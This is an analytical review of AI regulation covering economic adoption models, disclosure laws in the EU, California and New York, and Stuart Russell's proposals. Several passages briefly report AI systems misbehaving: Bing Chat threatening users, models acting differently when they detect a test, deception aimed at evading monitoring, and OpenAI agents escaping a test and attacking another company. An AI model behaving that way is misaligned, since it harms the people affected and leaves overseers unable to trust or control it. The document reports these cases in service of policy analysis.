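In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) model an economy with many sectors, each of which can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster but might cause a disaster. A disaster would damage every sector using the new technology, in proportion to how capable the technology had become, and some of those sectors couldn't switch back. Nobody knows at first whether a disaster is coming, but each year without one makes one seem less likely. This learning depends only on time, so it would be just as fast if hardly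 anyone used the technology.

For a sector equally suited to both technologies, switching is worthwhile when:

*N* − *O* > *μλη* × [*O* / (*ρ* − *g*ₒ) + (*δ* − 1)*N* / (*ρ* − *g*ₙ)]

*N* and *O* are the sector's yearly output with the new and the old technology, so the left side is the immediate gain from switching. The right side is the expected loss. *μ* is the probability that the new technology is dangerous, *λ* is the yearly rate of disaster if it is dangerous, and *η* is the chance that the sector can't switch back. The bracket is the loss to a sector that can't switch back, which is the output it could have had from the old technology plus the damage in excess of the new technology's output. *δ* is the damage as a multiple of output, *ρ* is the rate at which people discount the future, and *g*ₒ and *g*ₙ are the growth rates of the old and new technologies.

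The best plan is to adopt the technology slowly, starting with the sectors where a disaster would do the least damage. When the damage would be large, a faster-improving technology should generally be adopted more slowly. As *g*ₙ gets close to *ρ*, the last term in the bracket becomes very large, because the damage grows almost as fast as people discount it. The benefits also grow, but most of them lie far in the future, so a short delay loses little.

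Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate this with a new technology that has a 20 percent chance of being dangerous. If it is dangerous, the disaster comes after 20 years on average. They assume that half of the affected sectors can't switch back and that the damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. After 20 years without a disaster, the probability of danger falls to about 8 percent. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the technology raises growth from 2 to 2.6 percent a year, and almost 60 years if it raises growth to 3.8 percent.

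These figures depend on guesses. The 20 percent, for example, is double the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, to allow for lesser disasters. The result about faster growth also reverses in sectors where the damage would be smaller than the output. The more robust finding is that private companies adopt the technology too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. They may also adopt it in the wrong order, because a use that is disastrous for society, such as spreading disinformation, can be profitable for the company. Acemoglu and Lensman show that a government can improve the outcome by temporarily keeping the technology out of the most dangerous sectors while letting others use it. Bryan and Teodoridis doubt early rules but cite this idea with approval, and would keep AI out of nuclear plants until its use in less dangerous industries has shown that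 people can control it.

In a 2025 article in *Economic Policy*, Gans instead assumes that a regulator can discover harm only by watching people use the technology. His model has two periods. If half the economy adopts a harmful technology in the first, the regulator has a 50 percent chance of detecting the harm before the second. If everyone adopts it, the regulator is certain to detect the harm.

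Here is an example of his model with invented numbers. Full adoption brings a benefit of 1 in each period, but there is a 27 percent chance that it also does 4 units of damage. The second period counts for 90 percent as much as the first. Without learning, adoption has an expected value of 1 − 0.27 × 4 = −0.08 in the first period, so the regulator should refuse. But suppose the regulator can learn from use and then withdraw a harmful technology. There is a 73 percent chance that the technology is safe and brings another benefit of 1, so the expected value of full adoption is:

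−0.08 + 0.9 × 0.73 × 1 = +0.58

It is now worth accepting a small expected loss to find out. If nobody could undo adoption, the regulator should be much more careful. The best first step would then be adoption by about 45 percent of the economy, with an expected value of only 0.07.

Gans compares learning from use with "lab learning", his name for the kind of learning that Acemoglu and Lensman assume. The table shows how each affects adoption in the first period, compared with no learning. An optimistic regulator is one who would allow the technology even without learning more.

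| How regulators learn | If adoption is reversible | If adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| From use | Faster | Slower for an optimist, often faster for a pessimist |
| In the lab | No change | Slower for an optimist, no change for a pessimist |

The two papers therefore don't contradict each other. If people learn nothing from using the technology that they wouldn't learn anyway, early adoption only exposes more of the economy to disaster, but delaying adoption also delays the evidence when people can learn only through use.

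Both kinds of learning happen with AI. Gans suggests that lab tests work when a product behaves the same way outside the lab, as drugs and building materials largely do, but work less well when the harm depends on how people respond. For example, nobody could learn from a lab test how a chatbot will affect schools after students and teachers have spent several years adapting to it. But his model assumes that society survives the first period and can act on what it learned. That assumption is reasonable for the sort of harms he has in mind, such as job losses or misinformation, but not for a catastrophe that nobody would survive.

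Regulators may be able to act now and gather evidence at the same time. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) propose that a regulator first decide whether to allow a system's immediate release or require a limited trial. After a trial, the regulator would either approve the system or withdraw it. A trial provides evidence from actual use while exposing few people to the system's risks. It would still miss harms that appear only when millions of people, or large numbers of agents, use a system at once.

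"Waiting" also has a different meaning in these models than it does for Russell. Acemoglu and Lensman mean holding back the technology, while Russell meant holding back the rules as companies went on building. An argument for holding back the technology can be an argument against holding back the rules, because a government usually needs a rule to slow adoption.

### When a demand for evidence prevents evidence

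Bengio and colleagues describe the "evidence dilemma" that AI creates for governments. AI systems improve quickly, but evidence about their risks is slow to appear and hard to assess. Governments may entrench rules that don't work if they act too early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait for conclusive data. This is close to Collingridge's dilemma, with more emphasis on speed. Companies may replace one generation of models before researchers have finished studying it.

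Some politicians have asked for more evidence before regulating. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, an AI safety bill. He and several members of Congress objected that it addressed risks nobody had yet observed.

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that waiting for evidence before regulating can be self-defeating, because companies hold much of the evidence and have reasons not to share it. When Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users in February 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Companies also have a reason not to write dangers down, since lawyers commonly warn them that an engineer's email about a possible defect could later help someone sue. If governments wait for evidence that companies would produce only under regulation, they may never get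 it.

A good safety record can also be misleading. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it broke apart on its tenth, and Casper and colleagues note that those successes made engineers more willing to neglect warnings. There may be no direct evidence of harm from a rare catastrophe until it happens.

Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with their systems, from process regulation, which limits how they go about it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, while a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. Casper and colleagues accept that weak evidence can be a good reason to postpone a substantive rule, but they argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules. They list 15 policies that would produce more evidence, such as registering the most powerful models, requiring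 outside risk assessments, protecting whistleblowers and making companies report serious incidents. By their count in February 2025, the EU had fully adopted nine of these policies and Britain only one.

A duty to report serious incidents doesn't require policymakers to foresee which incidents will happen. It therefore answers one of the best arguments for waiting, which is that policymakers may fail to foresee AI's risks, as they did with language models in 2021.

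One objection is that paperwork burdens companies, especially small ones. Casper and colleagues answer that it costs far less than restrictions on products, and that the largest developers have already promised to do much of it. Winter and Bullock, who oppose strict rules for now, agree, and estimate that one American reporting rule, which the government proposed under President Biden and later dropped, would have required about five companies to send an email every few months. Another objection is that collecting information now will lead to heavier regulation later. That may well be true, but it would happen because people found the information persuasive, and keeping voters ignorant to stop them from choosing stricter laws is hard to defend.

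A more serious problem is that companies can comply without revealing much. A company can report only the incidents it notices, and a risk assessment depends on how hard the assessor looked. Casper and colleagues propose publishing redacted versions of the documents and letting courts compare a company's practices with those of its peers, which should discourage the least informative documents. These measures would do less about risks that the whole industry overlooks.

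They also compare calls for evidence about AI with the tobacco industry's long campaign for more research. The comparison is a fair warning about how companies can use doubt, but it doesn't show that today's doubts are insincere. Scientists had good evidence that smoking was harmful while the industry was still disputing it, whereas there is little evidence about some AI catastrophes.

Process rules don't prevent much harm directly. In the worked example, they would mainly lower *q* by helping researchers confirm the danger sooner. Each 10-percentage-point reduction in *q* would be worth 0.79 when the harm is 100, and about 8 when it is 1,000. A reporting rule that achieved this at a cost of 0.2 would be worth far more than it cost, but it would be worth nothing if the government didn't act on the reports.

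### Rules that wait for a trigger

Legislators can also decide in advance what will happen if a warning sign appears. For example, a law could say that once a model can guide an untrained person through making a dangerous virus, its developer must protect it against theft and get approval before releasing it. Winter and Bullock call such rules "if-then commitments". People who disagree about whether the danger will ever come can still agree on what to do if it does, since those who think it never will should expect the rule to impose almost no burden.

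Companies have already acted on warning signs of this kind without a law requiring it. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons.

A trigger saves time because the legislature has already written the rule when the evidence arrives. Suppose that in the worked example a trigger-based rule costs 1, and only if the danger appears. Because legislators wrote it early, it prevents 60 percent of the harm instead of 80. Its expected loss is 4.1 + 5.9*q*. If having the rule ready cuts *q* from 50 percent to 20 percent, the expected loss is about 5.3, compared with about 6.1 for ordinary waiting and 6 for a permanent rule now.

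But this assumes that someone always notices the warning sign. If the test detected only half of dangerous systems, the expected loss would be about 7.6, worse than either alternative. The test would have to detect about 85 percent of them to do better than the permanent rule.

The main weakness of trigger-based rules is that the developer usually runs the test. A company that must delay a valuable product if it finds a dangerous ability has a reason not to look hard for one. Bengio and colleagues observe that developers have incentives to keep important information to themselves. They also describe an "evaluation gap", meaning that tests before release don't reliably predict what a system will do in use. Even an honest company could therefore miss a dangerous ability, particularly if its model behaves differently when it detects a test.

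Outside testers and protection for whistleblowers would help, and so would safety requirements that apply when the evidence is unclear, unless a company can rule out the danger. If a requirement takes effect only when a test shows danger, a company with a missing or badly designed test is free to go ahead. Applying the requirement by default means the company has to find a better test to avoid it. The developers who added safeguards in 2025 were following this approach. Its drawback is that it will sometimes hold back harmless systems, and more often when the tests are weaker.

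Legislators also have to choose a threshold for regulation that won't go out of date. SB 1047 would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. In January 2025, a few months after the veto, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading reasoning model. Winter and Bullock note that the final training run for the model it was built on apparently cost less than $6 million. That figure leaves out earlier research and experiments, but the threshold would still have needed changing, which would have required another law. Winter and Bullock would let an agency update such definitions, though they accept that this gives unelected officials more power.

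### What faster progress does to *q*

AI progressed much faster in 2026 than the institutions that might regulate it. Bengio and colleagues, using evidence published before December 2025, wrote that agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that would take a person about half an hour. A year later, agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. AI also speeds up its own development. Winter and Bullock noted in April that engineers at some leading companies already reported AI writing most of the code for the next generation of systems.

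Since *q* is the chance that harm comes before the later rule, it depends on how long each takes to arrive. If both have a constant chance of arriving each year, then:

*q* = average time to the rule / (average time to the rule + average time to the harm)

Suppose it takes 3 years on average to confirm the danger and bring a rule into force, and 6 years on average for a dangerous technology to do its harm. Then *q* is 3/9, or 33 percent, and waiting is better than a permanent early rule in the worked example. If faster progress halves the time to harm, *q* rises to 3/6, or 50 percent, which is just past the limit. The government would have to halve its own time too to bring *q* back to 33 percent.

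Part of that time might shrink as AI systems become more capable. More capable systems also produce more warnings, such as the escape of OpenAI's agents from a test in July 2026, so researchers may confirm the danger sooner. Legislation is harder to speed up. The EU's duties for high-risk systems are due to start more than six years after the first draft of the AI Act. Winter and Bullock add that a government needs years to recruit experts and set up secure testing, and that if it starts only when the danger is unmistakable, it will probably be too late for a measured response.

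Winter and Bullock give an example from 2026 of a dangerous ability that arrived before any rule about it. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model found thousands of previously unknown software flaws, many of them critical. They think a company could probably have legally released a similar model to the public without warning, although attackers might have used it to do a great deal of damage.

Faster progress also makes detailed rules go out of date sooner, which is a reason to wait. If an early rule prevents 40 percent of the harm instead of 60 percent, a *q* of 50 percent is no longer high enough to justify making it permanent. But if officials can replace the rule as they learn more, and the possible harm is 1,000, a rule that prevents 40 percent of it is worth adopting now if *q* is above 5 percent.

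## Rules that do not need a full theory of safe AI

In July 2023, Russell asked the United States Senate for general regulation of AI, four years after writing that such regulation should wait for provably safe systems. Nobody had yet worked out how to build those systems, as he admitted in his testimony, *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing* (2023), which his research group, the Center for Human-Compatible AI, published in full. He told a subcommittee that nobody knew how to write a rule that would prohibit exactly the systems that could wipe out humanity, or how to identify the weaker systems that might develop into them. Engineers had approved templates for nuclear power stations but none for a safe AI system. In his view, the usual ways of making language models safer were so unreliable that a reactor built to the same standard would leak all the time and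 often explode.

He nevertheless proposed a long list of rules. Companies would need a licence and would have to register their systems, their hardware and possibly their largest training runs. Every system would have to meet basic requirements, which he called necessary but not sufficient for safety. If a system copied itself, broke into other computers, gave guidance on biological weapons or defamed a real person, its maker would have to take it off the market. Makers would also need a reliable way to shut down a system and all its copies, and would have to use it if they detected something like self-replication. A new federal agency would write the detailed rules, because AI was changing too fast for Congress to keep up.

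### What Russell changed his mind about

Russell still held two of his premises from 2019: that "safe" had no precise general meaning for AI, and that research would eventually produce provably safe designs, which governments could then require.

He no longer thought waiting did less harm than regulating. Every AI researcher he had spoken to in the past year felt human-level AI was much closer than they had previously estimated. Anyone could also download a growing number of language models, which would make rules harder to enforce later. He told the senators that it was far better to prepare now, even if there turned out to be time to spare, than to prepare too late.

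Russell still thought a rule needs precise terms, so he named particular kinds of behaviour instead of requiring safety in general. But he no longer thought that engineers must already know how to comply. Under his proposal, the provider has to show that its system meets the criteria, and "if that's not possible, so be it." In 2019 he had treated engineers' ignorance as a reason not to have the rule, but by 2023 he treated it as a reason not to sell the product. He also expected the rules to reduce that ignorance, because companies would have to do more research on controlling their systems to comply.

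The testimony is less clear about when a company would have to show that its system was safe. Russell says makers of aircraft and medicines must do so before they sell anything, and he wants the same for AI. But he mostly describes withdrawing systems after they misbehave. The licence he describes is much weaker than an aircraft's certificate. He compares it to the roughly ten permits that each American restaurant needs, which don't stop about 50,000 new restaurants from opening every year. Inspectors can use such permits to see who is in business and to close a dangerous kitchen, but a similar licence would be weak evidence that a new AI model was safe.

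By 2026 Russell was insisting on approval first. In January, in Handelsblatt's *Es ist Zeit, den CEO loszuwerden* (2026), he defended the demand that nobody build human-level AI until there is a way to make it safe that convinces scientists and that the public broadly accepts. In September, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed that developers slow down together without stopping. Russell replied in The Guardian, as InternetUA's *Не сповільнювати, а сертифікувати* (2026) reports, that a new aircraft cannot enter service until it has passed every test and the government has certified it, even if that takes more than a year. He compared slowing down in the hope of finishing the safety work to Boeing launching a new aircraft every year and hoping there would be time for the tests. He found some common ground with Amodei, who had also written that models above a certain level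 of capability should need certificates.

Russell suggested that the risk of losing control of a superintelligent system should be no more than about one in 100 million a year. In January he had said that the acceptable risk of extinction was probably zero, but a system could in principle meet the new limit. If losing control killed all 8 billion people alive, that limit would allow an average of 80 deaths a year. Over a century, the risk would be about one in a million. According to Russell, some company leaders put the risk at one in ten or one in five. Such estimates usually cover the whole development of the technology, not a single year, but they are still at least 100,000 times his limit for a century.

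Testing could not confirm such a small risk, because by the 3/*p* formula used earlier for aircraft, it would take about 300 million years of operation without a loss of control. A developer would instead need a convincing argument based on how the system works, probably something close to the proofs that Russell wanted in 2019. At that time he wanted proof before governments wrote a general rule, and he now wants it before companies release a superintelligent system.

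He doubts that governments will act in time. In February 2026 he told NDTV that the head of one AI company had called a Chernobyl-scale disaster the best case, because it would get governments to regulate. This is a second-hand account of a private conversation, but it contrasts sharply with his 2019 description of an industry that would enforce safety on itself to avoid incidents such as a robot cooking the family cat.

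### Four kinds of rule

Governments can choose among several kinds of rule that don't depend on a general theory of safe AI. They require different amounts of knowledge.

| Rule | What a company must do | What regulators must know first |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural red line | Prevent its systems from doing a named thing, whatever their design | How to recognise the behaviour |
| Licensing | Get official approval before building or releasing a system | Who is applying, for a simple permit; how to test the system and how much risk to accept, for a safety certificate |
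| Disclosure and incident reporting | Publish its safety plans and test results, and report serious failures | Which information would be useful and what counts as an incident |
| Independent audit | Let an outsider check its claims or its systems | What to check them against, which can be the company's own plan |

A regulator can forbid a system to copy itself onto other computers without understanding why it might do so. But a red line still needs a maximum rate of violations. A chatbot that answers a billion questions a day and defames someone in one answer out of 100 million would defame ten people a day. If a single case meant withdrawal, no popular chatbot could stay on sale. Russell seems to accept that red lines need such limits. Stellar Moments, an unofficial summary of one of his online question sessions, reports him as saying that a system that impersonated a human once a month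 might be acceptable, while the limit for human extinction should be perhaps one in 100 million a year. A limit close to zero also makes sense for self-replication, because one copy can make others.

A company needs more knowledge to show in advance that its system won't cross a red line than an inspector needs to establish that it has. An unauthorised copy of a model on a stranger's server is enough evidence of a violation. Before release, the inspector would have to rely on tests that the model might recognise as tests, or on an understanding of its workings that nobody yet has.

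Withdrawal also fails when the developer has published the model's "weights", the numbers that training produces, because anyone can keep a copy and remove the model's safeguards. Daily Baltic's *Russell warns open-weight AI could put weapons in billions of hands* (2026) describes an interview in which Russell warned of this and suggested that manufacturers build a security lock into chips that nobody could remove. He had explained in 2023 how such a lock might work. At first a chip would run only software carrying the digital signature of an authorised producer, as many web browsers already require. Later the software would come with a mathematical proof of safety, which the chip would check. Only a few factories can make the most advanced chips, so a government would have few companies to supervise. But the lock would not affect chips already in use, and until the proofs existed, whoever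 authorised the producers would have great power over what everyone else could run.

Disclosure rules require the least knowledge. Officials can ask a company what dangers it tested for and what it found, without having to decide which results are acceptable. An audit can start from the same documents. If a company has promised to test every new model for help with biological weapons, an auditor only has to check that it did. Judging whether the tests were any good is harder and requires access to the model and people with the skill to test it.

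### The EU, California and New York

The existing laws on the most capable models rely mostly on disclosure. They use computing power to decide which models to cover, because a company can estimate it before training begins. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations for each of the model's parameters and each "token" (a word or part of a word) in the training text. A model with 500 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens would therefore need:

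6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹³) = 6 × 10²⁵ operations

The strictest EU duties would cover this model, but the two American laws would not.

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | 2 August 2025 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Training threshold for the strictest duties | 10²⁵ operations | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ operations |
| Minimum company revenue for the strictest duties | None | More than $500 million a year | More than $500 million a year |
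| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | "Without undue delay" | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Highest penalty | €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is more | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

In the EU, the maker of any general-purpose model must keep technical documents, help companies that build on the model understand it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Open-source models have some exemptions. The law presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. Its maker must then notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model (including by attacking its safeguards), assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Models on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

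These duties are almost as vague as a requirement to be safe. Independent experts filled in the details in a voluntary code of practice. The Commission published it in July 2025, less than a month before the duties began but well ahead of the delayed standards for high-risk systems. Under the code, companies define their own levels of risk and explain which they consider acceptable. They must also usually use outside evaluators, and they have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code. Meta refused, so it has to show in some other way that it complies with the duties.

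Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine these companies, test their models itself and make them restrict or withdraw a model. This last power is the closest thing in the three laws to what Russell asked for in 2023.

Governor Newsom signed SB 53 a year after vetoing the stricter SB 1047. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, he called the new law a blueprint for other states. A large developer must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and explain any important change to it within 30 days. When it releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessment and of any outside evaluators' role. About every three months, it must send the state's emergency office a summary of the risks from models it uses internally. The law also forbids misleading statements about catastrophic risk and protects employees who report dangers.

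The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) defines catastrophic risk fairly precisely. A single incident must be able to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage. The incident must also involve a model that helps with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's or user's control. The law doesn't set a maximum probability for such an incident. In the law's findings, the Legislature acknowledges that safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care", and that smaller companies' models may one day need legislation too.

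In June 2025, New York's legislators tried to go further by passing the RAISE Act, which would have banned the release of a model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December but objected that its obligations lacked "adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Her complaint resembles Russell's in 2019. The amended version, which she signed in March 2026, follows California's law closely and leaves out the ban. It gives the state's Department of Financial Services broad power to write further rules, so officials can make the duties more specific without returning to the legislature. BillTrack50 reports that a charge on large developers will fund the department's work.

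Regulators have had little time to enforce these rules. New York's law hasn't taken effect, and the Commission has been able to impose fines for only four months. In California, the first public dispute came in February 2026, when a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that OpenAI's own safety plan required. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the plan. A company that writes its own rules can benefit from unclear wording.

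### The fight over state laws

The federal government wants to stop states from regulating AI development. Valid federal law overrides, or pre-empts, state law, but as of December 2026 Congress has not passed a law that pre-empts SB 53 or the RAISE Act.

President Trump has tried to challenge state AI laws without Congress. His executive order of December 2025 set up a process for doing so, and in January the Attorney General created a team of lawyers to bring the cases. The memo creating it, the Department of Justice's *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026), repeats Trump's complaint that companies, particularly start-ups, would face 50 different sets of rules. But the law firm Baker Botts points out that creating the team doesn't displace any state law, because the Commerce Department must first identify a law and refer it, and the Justice Department must then act on the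 referral. The privacy group EPIC has contested every federal move, and in November it was still arguing that no president or agency can erase state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

Elon Musk's company xAI sued in April 2026 to block Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination, and the Justice Department joined the case. The law firm Proskauer thought this was the first time since the order that the federal government had tried to invalidate a state AI law. The government argues that Colorado violates the constitutional guarantee of equal protection by making companies prevent unintended differences in how their products affect people of different races and sexes. Even if it wins, that argument would not work against SB 53 or the RAISE Act, which are about catastrophes.

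Congress could settle the matter. Biometric Update reports that in March 2026 the White House proposed barring states from regulating AI development, while letting them keep general laws that prohibit fraud and protect children and consumers. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft bill that would override some state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The legal institute LawAI called it the best federal attempt so far, but opposed passing it without narrower pre-emption and somewhat stronger federal powers.

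Obernolte and Trahan introduced a revised bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) describes a national framework that would include independent evaluation. Nat Purser of AVERI, which promotes AI auditing, praised the bill's narrower pre-emption and strong auditing provisions in reactions collected by Capitol Releases. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026) expect differing state laws to survive the change of control but think it could bring a federal standard.

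A single national standard could be easier for companies to follow without making anyone less safe. But the main American laws written for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, are state laws. If Congress overrode them without replacing them, the country would go back to waiting for evidence and would have fewer ways to collect it.

### Acting without a dedicated law

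The United States has also restricted AI models with laws written for other purposes. *The Bomb They Built* (Wright, 2026) reports that on 13 June 2026 the Commerce Secretary told Anthropic that its two most capable models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, were now subject to export controls. Another company had claimed it could get past Mythos's safeguards, and officials considered the output a danger to national security. Anthropic thought the problem was narrow, but it switched off both models for every customer, including Americans.

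This gave officials something close to the power that Russell wanted, and they used it much faster than the EU could write a standard. But it lacked most of what an enforceable safety rule needs. There was no published definition of an unacceptable model, and no test or pass mark that Anthropic could meet to get its products back. More than 100 American institutions later regained access to Mythos while the public was still waiting for Fable. In *The Once And Future Fable #5*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called the arrangement an "ad hoc licensing regime". LawAI thought the episode showed why Congress should deal with such dangers through a transparent and democratic law. The episode also weakens the case for waiting until a good rule is ready, because a frightened government may act before then with whatever power it has.

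The Federal Trade Commission, which protects American consumers, has relied on its general power over unfair and deceptive business practices. CBS News reported in October 2026 that the agency had confirmed sending subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI, reportedly seeking documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. Later that month, according to Axios, it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Anthropic said the inquiry could lead to significant costs and change how it designs its models.

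The commission can bring a deception case without a theory of safe AI, by comparing what a company told its customers with what the company did. But a company can protect itself by promising less. Disclosure laws make that harder, because a developer that must publish a safety plan has to make some claims that officials can check.

### Where these rules could fail

A duty to prove safety may amount to a ban, because companies say they don't know how to meet any requirement on risk. They conclude that governments shouldn't impose one. Russell replies that nobody would accept that argument from the nuclear industry, and he is right that a company's ignorance is a poor reason to expose other people to danger. But his reply doesn't show that the benefits of a ban would outweigh the losses, which would include the medical advances and safer cars that Furman worries about losing.

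The effect of a safety duty depends on how much it covers. A rule against unauthorised self-copying would affect almost none of today's uses of AI. If companies had to prove a risk below one in 100 million for every chatbot, they would have to close services that millions of people use safely. Russell accepts that his standard would ban superintelligent systems until research showed how to meet it. He argues that people are entitled to stop an unacceptably dangerous technology, even after companies have invested trillions of dollars in it. That argument should be hard to dispute for anyone who believes the risk is anywhere near one in ten.

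Large companies may also gain too much influence over their regulator. In *Is AI really getting out of control?* (2026), Chatham House, a British research institute, took Anthropic's warnings about AI seriously but cautioned against using them as a pretext for entrenching American companies. In California, Anthropic supported SB 53, but the analysis by the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee lists two industry groups that opposed the bill and three more that opposed it unless legislators amended it. Some of these groups represent the largest technology companies, which suggests that the bill was not mainly a benefit to them. The revenue threshold also spares small competitors from the main duties, but this exempts even a small company with a dangerous model.

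Licensing carries a greater risk of regulatory capture than disclosure, because companies have more reason to influence an official who can keep their rivals off the market. New York's funding arrangement carries a smaller risk of the same kind. The charge on developers frees the regulator from the state budget, but only a handful of companies will pay it, and those companies will also know the most about the subject. Publishing the criteria and the reasons for each decision would help outsiders notice favouritism.

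Companies might respond to strict rules by moving abroad. This seriously weakens rules that apply where a company trains its models, but it matters much less for rules that apply where the company sells them. The EU's duties apply to any company that puts a model on the European market, wherever it is based. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* explains that New York's law covers models "developed, deployed, or operating" in the state. A developer can escape such rules only by giving up its customers there. But a rule about sales doesn't cover a model that a company keeps for its own use in another country, and a published model can cross any border.

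In 2023, Russell proposed an international agreement. He thought one should be possible because every state wants AI to remain under human control, and because governments had already agreed on nuclear safety and on the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. There is little sign of an agreement yet. Trump argues that legal limits would only weaken the United States and help China, but that concern is also a reason to want China bound by the same limits.

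The last worry is that disclosure alone will change very little. SB 53 mainly punishes a company for breaking its own plan, so a cautious plan creates more legal risk than a weak one. California's fines are also small. For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, the maximum would be $1 million, or 0.002 percent of revenue, compared with $1.5 billion, or 3 percent, in the EU.

SB 53 also doesn't require developers to report many revealing failures. A loss of control counts as a reportable incident only if it kills or injures someone. A model's deception of its developer counts only if it is meant to get around controls or monitoring, shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, and happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour. When OpenAI's agents escaped from a cybersecurity test in July 2026 and attacked another company, nobody was hurt. OpenAI could reasonably have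 argued that the law didn't require a report, even though regulators need warnings like this. The reports are confidential, and the public will see only an annual summary without company names, starting in 2027.

Legislators could fix much of this without waiting for better science. They could require companies to report a model's escape from a test even if no one was hurt, and set fines as a share of revenue. They could also restore the yearly outside audits that an earlier draft of SB 53 would have required from 2030. Even if an auditor couldn't tell whether a model was safe, she could check whether the company had run the tests it promised and described the results honestly.

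## When customers pay for safety

Disclosure laws give the public more information about AI systems, but they mostly leave developers to decide how safe to make them. Russell expected customers to give developers a reason to build safer systems by paying more for those that misbehave less.

Suppose a travel agency pays $50,000 a year in compensation because its chatbot gives wrong answers about refunds. A more careful model would reduce that to $10,000. The agency should be willing to pay up to $40,000 a year more for the careful model, and a developer who can supply the extra care for less than that can profit from it, even if neither company values safety for its own sake.

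### The success of InstructGPT

In 2022, OpenAI produced the best early evidence for Russell's claim. Its GPT-3 model had learned to predict the next word of internet text, not to do what users ask. When someone asked it in French for a short story about a frog who travels back to ancient Greece, it replied with more requests for stories.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI dealt with this. About 40 contractors wrote examples of good answers, which GPT-3 learned to imitate. The contractors then ranked several answers to the same request, and a second model learned to predict their rankings. Finally, the researchers trained GPT-3 to give answers that the second model would score highly, and called the result InstructGPT.

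The contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. They preferred InstructGPT 85 percent of the time when both models had 175 billion. On tasks where the answer should have used only information in the request, InstructGPT made things up in 21 percent of answers, compared with 41 percent for GPT-3.

The safety training for the largest InstructGPT took less than 2 percent of the computing that GPT-3 had needed. The training made the model worse at some standard language tests, but the researchers recovered most of that loss by mixing in some of GPT-3's original training data. They thought this mattered commercially, because developers might not adopt a method that made their models much less capable. Later that year OpenAI released ChatGPT, which it had trained in much the same way and which became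 very popular.

This is good evidence that people want a system that does what they ask, but weaker evidence that they will pay for safety. The judges were paid contractors, and nobody asked them to choose between products at different prices. They also judged mainly how helpful the answers were. InstructGPT was less toxic than GPT-3 when the researchers told it to be respectful, about equally toxic when they gave no such instruction, and much more toxic when they told it to be toxic. A model that follows instructions better is also more useful to a customer with bad intentions.

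Even an ordinary business may want something that is bad for its users. Ouyang and colleagues give the example of a customer who wants a model that keeps users on its platform for as long as possible.

### How much safety a business buys

Many people use AI through another company's product, like the travel agency's chatbot. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, works out how much each company in such a market would spend on safety. One provider sells access to a language model to several competing client firms, and the game has four stages:

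1. The provider decides how much safety training to give the model.
2. Each client bargains with the provider over the fee for using it.
3. Each client decides how much safety training to add for its own product.
4. The clients decide how much to sell, and prices adjust until customers buy all of it.

Only the clients bear the losses from accidents, through damaged reputations or penalties. The provider still has a reason to invest in safety, because it can charge clients a higher fee for a safer model.

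A client's target for safety training, measured in training examples, is:

*k* = (*βbA*/*λ*)^(1/(1+*β*))

*b* is the avoidable accident cost for each unit the client sells, before any extra training. *β* is how quickly that cost falls as training increases. If *β* is 1, doubling the number of training examples halves the cost. *A* is how much the client's profit falls when its cost per unit rises by 1, and *λ* is the price of one more training example.

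The formula comes from minimising the sum of two costs. Accidents cost the client *Ab*/*k*^*β* in lost profit, and training costs *λk*. The client should keep adding examples until the next one costs as much as it saves. If *β* = 1, *λ* = 1 and *bA* = 10,000, the costs are:

| Training examples | Lost profit from accidents | Cost of training | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 200 | 50 | 250 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 200 |
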